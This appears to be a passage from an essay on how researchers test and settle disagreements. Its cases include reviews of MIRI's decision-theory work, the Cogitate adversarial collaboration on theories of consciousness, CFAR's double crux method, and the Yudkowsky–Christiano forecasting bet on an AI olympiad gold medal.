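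His objection that FDT is vague is harder to answer. FDT depends on facts about which physical processes compute the same function, and there may be no such facts. Suppose two calculators work identically except that one displays a minus sign where the other displays nothing. Whether they compute the same function depends on how people read the display. FDT's recommendation can also change abruptly if a predictor moves from simulating people to relying on a statistical sign of what they will choose. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories and was partly vague on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares had already acknowledged that they had no general account of what would follow if a function's output were different from what it is.

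*Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein defend FDT, passed peer review and appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Its publication shows that specialists found the theory worth discussing, but not that they accepted it.

### A funder asks whether the research is any good

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review several of MIRI's papers to help it decide whether to support MIRI's theoretical work. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the research had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work it could fund. Participants in one discussion had the overall impression that the papers they had reviewed were equivalent to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy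 still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had helped draw attention to risks from AI.

In September 2016, MIRI published its work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of this work from a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Partly because of this review, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017, two and a half times as much per year as before. Another reason was that it was now funding more AI safety work elsewhere, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer suggest that it considered MIRI's approach the best.

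Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical, and the new review had persuaded Open Philanthropy only that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. One expert's enthusiastic review can justify such a bet, but it is weaker evidence than it seems if the funder had already consulted several unenthusiastic experts. The reviewers could judge whether MIRI's proofs were correct and how difficult the results were, but they were much less able to judge whether assigning probabilities to unproved theorems would ever make an AI system safer, because that depends on what future AI systems are like. Similarly, Schwarz could compare FDT with the philosophical literature but could not determine whether engineers will need it.

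### How late the reviews came

Harwood and Gillen corrected a proof within two months of its publication, before Wentworth and Lorell had built much on it. Jenner and colleagues got Wentworth to withdraw an overstatement, but their review came about two years after he announced his project and a year and a half after the Telephone Theorem. FDT grew out of work that Yudkowsky and others had published online by 2010, so it had admirers for eight years before Schwarz's report.

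None of these reviews clearly changed the direction of the research. Wentworth was already working on finite systems when the reviewers recommended it. MIRI announced new research directions in 2018, but Open Philanthropy had increased MIRI's funding a year earlier, so the 2016 criticism probably wasn't the cause.

Harwood and Gillen's correction was probably quick more because of the kind of claim than because of their skill. They could point to a single inequality that didn't hold, and Lorell had no reason to argue. MacAskill and his opponents agree about the odds and about what FDT recommends in the bomb case, but they disagree about whether to judge a decision theory by its policies or by each choice, and neither side has said what would change its mind.

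## Rival theories of consciousness tested by their own proponents

Before they see the evidence, people in an adversarial collaboration have to say what would change their minds, unlike the two sides in the dispute over functional decision theory. The most thorough example on a subject that is hard to measure is Cogitate, in which proponents of two theories of consciousness helped design an experiment that could count against their own theories.

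### Kahneman's rules for a joint experiment

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critiques and replies in journals. He published an early example with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig in 2001. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that many people, after reading about a politically active woman called Linda, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if people estimated how many of 100 such women fit each description. Mellers was the arbiter. The experiments didn't end the dispute, and Kahneman and Hertwig wrote separate discussions of the results.

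The three also proposed rules for such projects, including these:

1. The two sides agree on a first experiment, and each looks for a result that would change its mind at least a little.
2. Each side says in advance how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. Everyone accepts that the first experiment will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose another, because people tend to think of new objections when they dislike a result.
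4. The arbiter controls the data and may publish even if one side pulls out.
5. Everyone signs the paper. If they still disagree, each side adds a discussion of limited length.

The second rule is a form of preregistration that covers the meaning of a result as well as the analysis.

### Two theories and where they disagree

PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and a broader 2024 count that found more than 200.

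The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole. A quantity called phi measures how much of that power the network would lose if it were split into independent parts. Tononi and his colleagues think phi is highest in a region at the back of the brain, where neurons have dense, grid-like local connections.

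Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Stanislas Dehaene advocates, holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. A sudden burst of activity called ignition starts the broadcast. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in it.

Nobody knows how to test the central idea of either theory directly, so Cogitate tested the proponents' claims about the brain, where the two theories differ most.

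### What Cogitate measured

Planning began at a meeting in Seattle in 2018, and the main results appeared in *Nature* seven years later. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the design in advance, and the leaders of both camps signed it. The preregistration also stated what would count as a pass or a failure and how to interpret each outcome.

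Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the experiment. It had 256 participants, who watched a series of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and participants looked out for a few target pictures. The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways:

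- **Functional MRI** (120 people) tracks blood flow and shows fairly precisely where activity occurs, but not when.
- **Magnetoencephalography, or MEG** (102 people), picks up magnetic fields outside the head and is precise about timing.
- **Electrodes inside the skull** (34 epilepsy patients) are precise about both, but only where surgeons have placed them.

The consortium did not completely separate the theories' proponents from the research. It says that theory-neutral teams did all the research, but the list of contributions in its history of the project, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, names Melanie Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as the head of one of the sites that recorded from patients. This probably made little difference, because others analysed the data.

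| What the test examined | IIT's prediction | Result | GNWT's prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where researchers can read what a person sees | Best at the back; adding prefrontal data doesn't help | Passed | The prefrontal cortex holds the picture's category and orientation | Category yes, orientation almost never |
| How the brain keeps a picture in mind | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Passed, though not for orientation | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it disappears | Only the first burst |
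| Which areas work together | Sustained synchrony among areas at the back | Failed | Brief synchrony between prefrontal and picture-selective areas | Failed on the registered measure, found on an exploratory one |

The missing second burst is the most serious problem for GNWT. When the picture disappears, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. The analysis was able to detect this pattern, since it found it in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

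IIT's prediction of sustained activity passed because 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, but any theory of vision would predict that some visual neurons do this. The first IIT prediction isn't distinctive either, since many rival theories share it, and the consortium had marked it as non-critical in advance. These passes are therefore little evidence for IIT over its rivals. IIT's prediction about synchrony was much more distinctive, and it failed.

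The evidence for that failure is weaker than the evidence against GNWT's claim about orientation. Ferrante and colleagues report Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios comparing "no effect" with "some effect". For orientation, the data from the prefrontal electrodes favour no effect by 2.4 to 3.1 bits. For sustained synchrony at the back of the brain, the electrode data favour no effect by 0.2 to 2.3 bits, and only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. MEG also favoured no synchrony.

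Nobody can observe another person's experience directly. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) points out that people can therefore accept the same data and still disagree about whether a theory has failed, unless they have agreed beforehand how to infer what someone experiences. Cogitate mostly avoided this problem by using pictures that everyone could see clearly. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment indicated that people had been conscious even of the pictures that didn't matter for their task. However, Cogitate never compared seen pictures with unseen ones, so it could show that a supposedly necessary process was missing, but not that any process produces consciousness.

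### Blaming the auxiliary assumptions

To get a prediction from a theory, researchers need auxiliary assumptions that connect it to something they can measure. If the prediction fails, they can blame an assumption and keep the theory. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) attributes to the philosopher Imre Lakatos the point that scientists can fend off any refutation this way.

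IIT's synchrony prediction depended on at least three auxiliary assumptions: that phi is highest at the back of the brain, that neurons which jointly produce an experience fire in synchrony at high (gamma) frequencies, and that the recordings could detect that synchrony. Tononi's camp kept the first and questioned the other two. They suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, that 12 electrodes were too few to find it, and that small eye movements, which became more frequent after half a second, had shifted the image to different neurons. They also objected that the consortium had relaxed the registered rule for choosing electrodes.

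The shortage of electrodes is a reasonable excuse, but the other explanations are less convincing. Ferrante and colleagues found synchrony at lower frequencies, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was mostly a by-product of the brain's immediate response to the picture. Restricting the analysis to active electrodes gave similar results. The leaders of both camps had also agreed beforehand that this combination of methods was the most conclusive available.

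Tononi and other proponents of IIT accepted that the prediction had failed but read the study as a whole as support for IIT's claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. The experiment didn't test that claim, because every participant also had a working prefrontal cortex. The proponents themselves describe a better test, which would switch off only a person's prefrontal cortex. IIT predicts that the person would still experience faces.

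GNWT's defenders can avoid refutation in similar ways. They can say that participants were watching for target pictures and had no reason to attend to the moment a picture disappeared. They can also argue that the recordings were too coarse to pick up orientation, because Cogitate didn't record single neurons and researchers have read visual content from individual prefrontal cells in monkeys. Dehaene (2026) still presents ignition as a key prediction of the theory in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture at the Collège de France. That is consistent with the bursts Cogitate found when pictures appeared, but it doesn't explain why there was no second burst when they disappeared.

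A failed prediction is stronger evidence against a theory when people were more confident, before the test, in the assumption it relied on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predicted effect has a 10 percent chance of not appearing if the theory and the assumption are both right, and a 70 percent chance if either is wrong. If everyone was 95 percent sure of the assumption, a failure provides 2.4 bits of evidence against the theory, and an observer who gave the theory a 50 percent chance should lower that to 16 percent. If they were only 60 percent sure, the failure provides 1.0 bit, and the observer should lower it to 33 percent. Someone who discovers only after the failure that the assumption was shaky is in effect moving from the first case to the second.

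Cogitate ranked its predictions by how central they were to each theory, which partly addresses this problem. Ferrante and colleagues also call for a formal method of combining evidence of different quality. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026) presents a second version of an index meant for such comparisons. Each camp could also take the simpler step of registering a probability for every assumption its prediction depends on.

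Changing an auxiliary assumption is sometimes justified because the assumption was wrong. Lakatos judged such a change by whether the revised theory makes new predictions that come true. "The synchrony is at lower frequencies" could pass this test in a new experiment, but "the recordings may have missed it" adds nothing until someone makes better recordings.

### The quarrel over whether IIT is science

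The consortium first presented its final results at a conference in New York in June 2023. There, Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports IIT, conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers 25 years earlier that researchers would by then have found a clear signature of consciousness in the brain. Nautilus presents Cogitate's results as backing for the concession. This is the clearest public concession connected with the project, but it was about the state of the field, and Koch didn't give up IIT.

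That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that the experiments had tested only predictions that don't follow from the theory's core. IIT also implies that some very simple systems are slightly conscious, which many critics find absurd. *Illuminating consciousness*, a review from May 2026, still describes some of IIT's claims as "contested as unfalsifiable".

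The critics were right that Cogitate left IIT's core untested, but the same is true of GNWT, which the letter didn't attack. If the tested predictions have nothing to do with IIT, its failures count for as little as its passes. IIT's proponents also named a result that would count against them and then admitted that it had occurred, which fits badly with calling the theory pseudoscience. The complaint would be much stronger if they kept replacing failed assumptions without ever testing the core.

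*Beyond Cortical Signatures* mentions the common view that the theories are "too well defended by auxiliary assumptions" but considers the measurements a more important problem. Better measurements would help with the disputes about electrodes and frequencies, but wouldn't show how to test whether consciousness is identical to integrated information.

### Further tests of the same theories

The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Cogitate as the first in a series of projects. Later projects have published plans for several experiments, but the publications from early 2026 don't yet report results. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Tononi, Koch and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop GNWT. In animals,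 researchers can place electrodes where the theories' predictions require them, so this work could show whether Cogitate didn't find the predicted synchrony because its recordings were too sparse.

Another project, Intrepid, compares IIT with rival accounts on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of its experiments. The blind spot is a small area of each eye that can't detect light. According to IIT, the way neurons are connected should affect how people experience space even when the neurons are inactive, so space should seem distorted across the blind spot. This prediction is closer to IIT's core than one about gamma frequencies. The theory leaders register their predictions, and the project will use a Bayesian analysis to compare the theories, which should make it easier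 to say how much each result matters.

### Agreeing on the data but not on its meaning

A recent collaboration in political psychology also ended with different interpretations, although both of its studies went largely as planned. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals, the two groups are equally rigid, or people at both extremes are the most rigid.

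The team first listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and dropped any that a team member considered flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it. The team also tested political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. The statements in one such pair were that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors.

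In two preregistered studies with 6,181 people, participants rated how accurate such statements were, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again on a scale from −100 to 100. In the first study, liberals moved towards the evidence by 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, liberals moved by 14.7 points and conservatives by 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates.

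All the researchers accepted these numbers and agreed that the effects were very small. But they expected supporters of both views to see the results as fairly strong support for their own, the first because the difference was consistently in one direction and the second because it was so small.

Kahneman's second rule could have prevented some of this. The team chose not to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, because any cutoff seemed arbitrary and they regarded interpretation as part of the collaboration. But even an arbitrary cutoff would have been useful. If the first camp had said that a difference below three points would count against its view, these results would have done so. The researchers did agree that they might need to update their beliefs, and that psychologists should study when people are rigid instead of which side is more rigid.

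### Using AI to draft the test

Much of the work in an adversarial collaboration comes before the experiment, when people who distrust each other have to agree on what they disagree about. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used large language models for part of this work. The dispute was about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they overestimate it more when the group is also a minority where they live.

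The models extracted each side's claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers then turned the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and by more when the group was also a minority in their own community. When the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

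This is a better outcome than in Cogitate or the rigidity study, but it is hard to credit the AI. The question was narrow, and changing one's mind about it is much easier than giving up a theory of consciousness after decades of work. Mellers and colleagues also didn't compare their procedure with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. They suggest that a model can serve as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer, which might persuade more people to take part. But the model could still describe either side inaccurately, so each camp needs to check the model's summary of its position.

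### Is it worth doing if nobody converts?

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote both the rigidity study and the AI-assisted one, argue that adversarial collaboration improves science even if no participant changes sides, partly because each side can veto methods that favour the other. They also expect such projects to find smaller and more complicated effects than the participants had reported before, which makes the method unattractive in a profession that rewards big claims.

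The rigidity study illustrates the veto, since 43 of the 44 measures drew an objection from at least one expert. But a veto can remove good measures as well as biased ones. If each side rejects the measures it expects to do badly on, the surviving measure may be the one least able to separate the views, and we would then expect a tiny effect. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that other measures would almost certainly give different results. They leave it to future research to compare the effects found in adversarial collaborations with those in the adversaries' earlier papers.

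There seems to be no published count of how many adversarial collaborations finish or collapse, or how often someone changes their mind. The published cases probably make the method look more workable than it is, because a project that fails during planning rarely leads to a paper. Koch says in an Allen Institute press release by Dueweke that researchers seldom use the method because it is so challenging.

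Cogitate still supports a modest version of Clark and Tetlock's claim. Before it, either camp could have dismissed the other's findings as the product of favourable methods. Now outsiders can see that GNWT's second burst was missing under conditions its leading advocate had approved. Other researchers can also reanalyse the recordings, including those that *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes. These gains don't depend on Dehaene or Tononi changing his mind, but they took seven years and a large international team.

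### Collaborations without an experiment

In many conceptual disputes, the two sides have no experiment to agree on. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports finding no philosophy article that used a rigorous adversarial method, and suggests that theorists give up their theories less readily when no experiment can count against them. A companion paper, *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), offers a template based on two projects in which the researchers McQueen and Müller took turns as advocate and critic.

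In the first, McQueen defended a proposal he had developed with Chalmers, which uses IIT to describe how consciousness might make quantum systems settle into definite states. Müller doubted that the proposal could remain simple enough to test. With a neutral mediator, Ian Durham, they worked through the smallest case that raised the problem. They found that if the speed at which the systems settle has to reflect differences between experiences, the equations need surprisingly many extra terms. McQueen accepted this drawback of his own proposal without an experiment.

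In the second project, McQueen had to write the strongest version of Müller's theory under Müller's supervision before he could object to it. Jenner and colleagues similarly checked their account of natural abstractions with Wentworth, but McQueen and Müller made the check a formal step. This prevents an author from replying that the critic misunderstood the theory. In conceptual work, the assumption that the critic understood the theory is often the easiest auxiliary assumption to blame.

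## Double crux and the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Unlike most people who disagree about an idea, McQueen and Müller had a mediator and a narrow mathematical question. For people with neither, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, taught double crux, a method that needs only two people and a conversation. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano tried something similar in writing, looking for a prediction that would distinguish their views of how AI will develop.

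### How the method works

People who argue to win have a reason to hide what their view depends on. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in CFAR's handbook, describes someone who buries the real reason among eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the others. Each person knows the structure of their own beliefs far better than the other does, so if both want to find the truth, they can save a lot of effort by telling each other which reasons to challenge.

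The handbook gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be about confidence, such as 60 percent against 90 percent.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, pick specific cases, and talk about what to do rather than what to believe.
3. Look for a double crux. Each person names claims that would change their mind, and the two compare lists or search together.
4. Check it. Each person imagines learning the answer and asks whether they would really change their mind.
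5. Repeat, starting from the new claim, until the disagreement is about something they can look up or test.

A double crux succeeds when both people accept the same if-then statement. In Sabien's example, they agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but research can help answer that.

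In an invented conversation, Ana wants the local school to require uniforms, and Ben doesn't. Ben first objects that poor families would have to pay for them. Ana asks whether he would support uniforms if the school gave them away. He says no, so cost isn't a crux for him and they drop it. Ana says she mainly wants children to stop bullying each other over clothes. Ben replies that they'll pick on shoes and phones instead. Ana admits that if he is right, she has no good reason to want uniforms. Ben says he would accept uniforms if bullying fell.

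They now have a candidate and agree to compare reports of bullying at three nearby schools before and after each introduced uniforms. Ben then imagines reading that reports fell by 5 percent and realizes he would still oppose uniforms. He would need a fall of about 25 percent to support them, while 10 percent would be enough for Ana. They therefore know before looking that a result between those two figures would leave them disagreeing.

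### Evidence from CFAR's workshops

Sabien calls the method preliminary and writes that it "has yet to receive formal study". Most of the support for it comes from people who taught it or attended a workshop. A CFAR staff member posted ratings from 124 people who had just learned the method and practised it in pairs for about 20 minutes. Of these, 49 percent said they had found a double crux. Participants also rated the conversation's value from 0 to 10.

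| Participants | Number | Average value of the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found a double crux | 61 | 8.08 |
| Didn't, or only "almost" or "sort of" | 63 | 7.56 |
| Found an interesting disagreement easily | 86 | 8.14 |
| Found one less easily | 38 | 7.08 |

People who found a double crux rated the conversation half a point higher than those who didn't. People who easily found something to disagree about rated it one point higher than those who didn't. So most of the value people reported doesn't seem to depend on finding a double crux. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, and participants who paid for a workshop may be inclined to rate it well.

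CFAR also made one informal comparison. At one workshop, two instructors taught half the group double crux, while Sabien talked with the other half about what makes conversations go well or badly. The double crux group was later noticeably better at resolving disagreements. But Sabien noticed that nobody had told his half to turn their disagreement into concrete observations or predictions. The advantage may therefore have come from that step, which people can use without looking for a crux.

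The method did not spread far beyond people close to CFAR, according to *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*. Members of local groups who met to practise it often struggled to find anything to disagree about, or found that they differed over basic values. The post lists dozens of skills and attitudes that the method seems to require, including listening well, noticing one's own defensiveness and trusting the other person. One reader had twice tried to discuss a practical question with a fellow utilitarian and ended up debating how to add up different people's welfare. That reader and others asked for a full public example of the method working. In reply, one person who had watched a live demonstration said they had learned more from it than from anything written, while another felt that neither speaker represented their own view.

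### Many small reasons instead of one

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, published the best-known objection to double crux in October 2017. He argued that a well-considered belief usually rests on many considerations, none of which would reverse it alone. His examples included whether God exists and whether Britain should raise its top rate of tax. If single cruxes are rare, two people will seldom share one.

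Suppose someone starts at even odds and has five independent reasons for a belief, each of which doubles the odds. The odds are then 32 to 1, or 97 percent. If a critic refutes one of the reasons, the odds are still 16 to 1, or 94 percent. A person who reached 32 to 1 through a single reason would drop to 50 percent if a critic refuted it. Only the second person has a crux, but most of us would say that the first has the better-supported belief.

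Lewis also pointed out that a strict crux limits how confident someone can be. If a person would give up belief B on learning that C is false, then B can't be true without C in that person's view, so

P(B) ≤ P(C)

Someone who is 90 percent sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60 percent sure that it would cause a recession, can't consistently call the recession a crux. Lewis offered 5-to-1 odds that people trained in the method would be inconsistent in this way for more than a quarter of the cruxes they named. This is a good test because it requires only a list of beliefs with probabilities, not participants' impressions of how a conversation went.

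He worried that the method could even do harm. Two people who agree that everything depends on C may spend an hour on C and leave more confident, when their mistake was to give C so much weight. He preferred an approach he had seen very good philosophers use. They each offer their strongest considerations, rank them by how much changing their mind about each would affect their confidence, and work down the list, moving on when a topic stops being productive. A consideration doesn't have to matter to both of them.

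### How the instructors replied

Eli Tyre, who had done a lot of CFAR's recent work on the method, agreed with much of this. He thought most of the value came from habits such as asking "what would change my mind?" in ordinary conversation, and he wasn't convinced that double crux was the best framework. But he had found single cruxes more often than Lewis expected, especially when two people with similar goals were deciding what to do.

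Tyre's explanation was that many reasons can depend on one unstated assumption. For example, he has lots of evidence that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of it would become irrelevant if he learned that he was standing on the Moon. In a real conversation about open borders, one person was astonished that the other expected immigration to barely increase. They settled that point with published statistics and a rough estimate.

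This is a fair reply to the arithmetic above, which assumed that the five reasons were independent. If all five depend on the same assumption, that assumption is a crux even though none of the reasons is. But the reply doesn't establish how often this happens in research, where people have usually argued about a question for years and had time to notice such assumptions.

Sabien replied that most people don't weigh evidence as carefully as Lewis supposed, and that they have one reason that matters and others they added later. He accepted that careful thinkers would then get less out of the method, which would make it less useful for experts. He said he would value the method highly if people could find a double crux in 40 to 70 percent of disagreements, and would be inclined to stop working on it if the figure was 10 to 25 percent. The workshop figure of 49 percent falls within the higher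 range, but those participants picked their own topics and decided for themselves what counted as a double crux.

The staff member who posted the ratings gave a different answer, which was that being a crux is a matter of degree. On this probabilistic version, the important number for a belief A and a possible crux B is

P(A | B) − P(A | not B)

or how much more likely A seems if B is true than if it is false. In the invented conversation, Ana might put the chance that uniforms are a good idea at 90 percent if they reduce bullying and 20 percent if they don't, a difference of 70 points. Cost might make a difference of 5 points. People can then start with whatever has the largest difference, an idea close to the numerical measures of crux quality that forecasters have since used.

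Lewis objected that this was no longer double crux but the older advice to look for key considerations. He seems right, and the staff's accounts differed. Sabien expected one dominant crux for most beliefs, while his colleague expected many. The advice is still good, though, because asking for the two conditional probabilities makes people say how much a claim matters to them before they spend an hour on it.

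### Two views that predict the same next five years

Yudkowsky and Christiano both believed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but they disagreed about whether it would arrive smoothly or abruptly. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* argues that before anyone builds a superintelligent AI, slightly weaker systems will already have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky thought life could look fairly normal until a sudden jump in AI ability. He went through the essay in September 2021, in the first of a series of written conversations, and the two already disagreed there about how to describe the dispute. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from 2021.

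Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted predictions that would show who was right early enough for the answer to matter. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything. He listed areas where he expected Yudkowsky to predict less accurately than he would, such as how often trends break, where AI profits will come from and how much companies will spend. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would forecast the next few years by extrapolating the same trends, because his own view allowed for ordinary progress right up to a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

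Several candidates failed:

| Candidate | Why it didn't lead to a bet |
| --- | --- |
| The world economy doubles in some four-year period before the world ends | Yudkowsky could win only once the end looked close |
| Someone spends $10 trillion on training one AI model | Christiano didn't expect this until after the danger had passed either |
| Ordinary good programmers earn $10 million a year | Christiano didn't expect many of these |
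| Machine translation grows gradually | Christiano meant its economic value, while Yudkowsky expected jumps in use that might earn little |
| Romantic chatbots earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earn $10 billion | Yudkowsky suspected that the chatbots might already earn this in China, and that some niche for existing self-driving technology might earn the $10 billion |

Yudkowsky thought the first three were more likely if Christiano was right. Christiano later offered a version of the first, giving more than a 25 percent chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 percent before 2045. He admitted that the terms were unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

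Yudkowsky and Christiano may have had a real crux that nobody could check. In a discussion with them and Cotra, Rob Bensinger asked about an algorithm that reasons about science as well as a person without needing vast computing power. If such an algorithm exists and is within reach, a sudden jump looks much more plausible, but the only clear way to find out is for someone to discover it.

Without an agreed prediction, it was hard to tell whose view a new result supported. According to another transcript of Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky suggested in November 2021 that, if the reports were true, EfficientZero, a new algorithm for learning to play Atari games, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". Two weeks earlier, he had mentioned another result as a tiny piece of evidence for Christiano's view. He deserves credit for noting both, but neither man had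 said beforehand what such results would show.

### A forecast about a mathematics contest

They finally disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if AI systems made shocking progress on proving theorems in 2023 and reached gold-medal standard in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1 percent, and soon put the chance by the end of 2025 at less than 4 percent. When someone mentioned that the forecast for 2025 on the site Metaculus was about 8 percent, Yudkowsky doubled it and said his own probability was at least 16 percent.

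Christiano then went through the problems from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very good theorem-proving program attempting them. Gold looked out of reach in four of those years and tough but possible in another four, and he could picture the program winning it in the other two. He had also forgotten how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold. He wrote that he felt bad about his 4 percent estimate and raised it to 8 percent.

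This is the clearest change of mind in the exchange, and it happened years before the result. At 4 percent, Christiano would have lost two bits to Yudkowsky on a gold medal, and the change halved that loss to one bit.

Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the final terms in February 2022. He gave less than 8 percent to gold at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated this as exactly 16. The stakes were reputation rather than money:

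- If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits.

Both expected no gold, so both expected to learn very little. If Christiano's 8 percent was right, the average evidence in his favour was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky's 16 percent was right, the average in his favour was 0.05 bits. Matching the 1.2 bits from the invented chatbot test would take about 30 independent bets like this one. Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would be better.

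### Gold in July 2025

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter on the post reports that the prediction market on the question then resolved to "yes", "with Paul confirming".

The two men had not predicted quite the same thing, which caused some confusion at first. Christiano required an AI built before the olympiad to win gold under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky had said only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, and the title of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* also ends with that date. When the first claim of gold appeared, one reader thought it did not yet satisfy the terms of the bet, and another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording. The difference didn't matter in the end, but if the models had solved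 only four problems in July and a better one had reached gold standard on old problems in November, each man could have claimed victory.

Yudkowsky's one-bit advantage is only over Christiano. A forecaster who said 50 percent would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.6 bits and Christiano by 2.6. One commenter on the 2022 post registered 30 percent, on intuition alone, and beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 percent. This made Christiano uneasy at the time, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion.

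### What Christiano had said he would conclude

Christiano had written down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts, much as Kahneman's rules for adversarial collaborations require. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. These are updates of 1.0 and 1.2 bits. The comment that reports his confirmation of the result doesn't record whether he made them.

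By the strict definition, the olympiad was hardly a crux even for Christiano, since an AI gold would have moved him from doubting a hard takeoff to being undecided. A change of 20 points still makes it an important consideration in Lewis's sense. The post has no matching list of what Yudkowsky would conclude if AI failed to win gold, and that result would have been only 0.13 bits of evidence, which would have given him little reason to conclude anything.

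Christiano also called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said the result would reveal little about whether trends continue, because theorem proving had hardly any trend to extend, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded areas, because few people had invested in theorem proving. A reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's was far too strong a response to one bet on which neither had spent much effort, and Christiano largely agreed.

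Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the contest was a poor measure of new ability that year because of bad luck with the problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. Google had already announced a model that solved a problem rated 30 on the US olympiad, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. With no problem rated between 25 and 50, the new models could not show a slight improvement on those results. Epoch AI does credit them with greater reliability, since they had only one attempt and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

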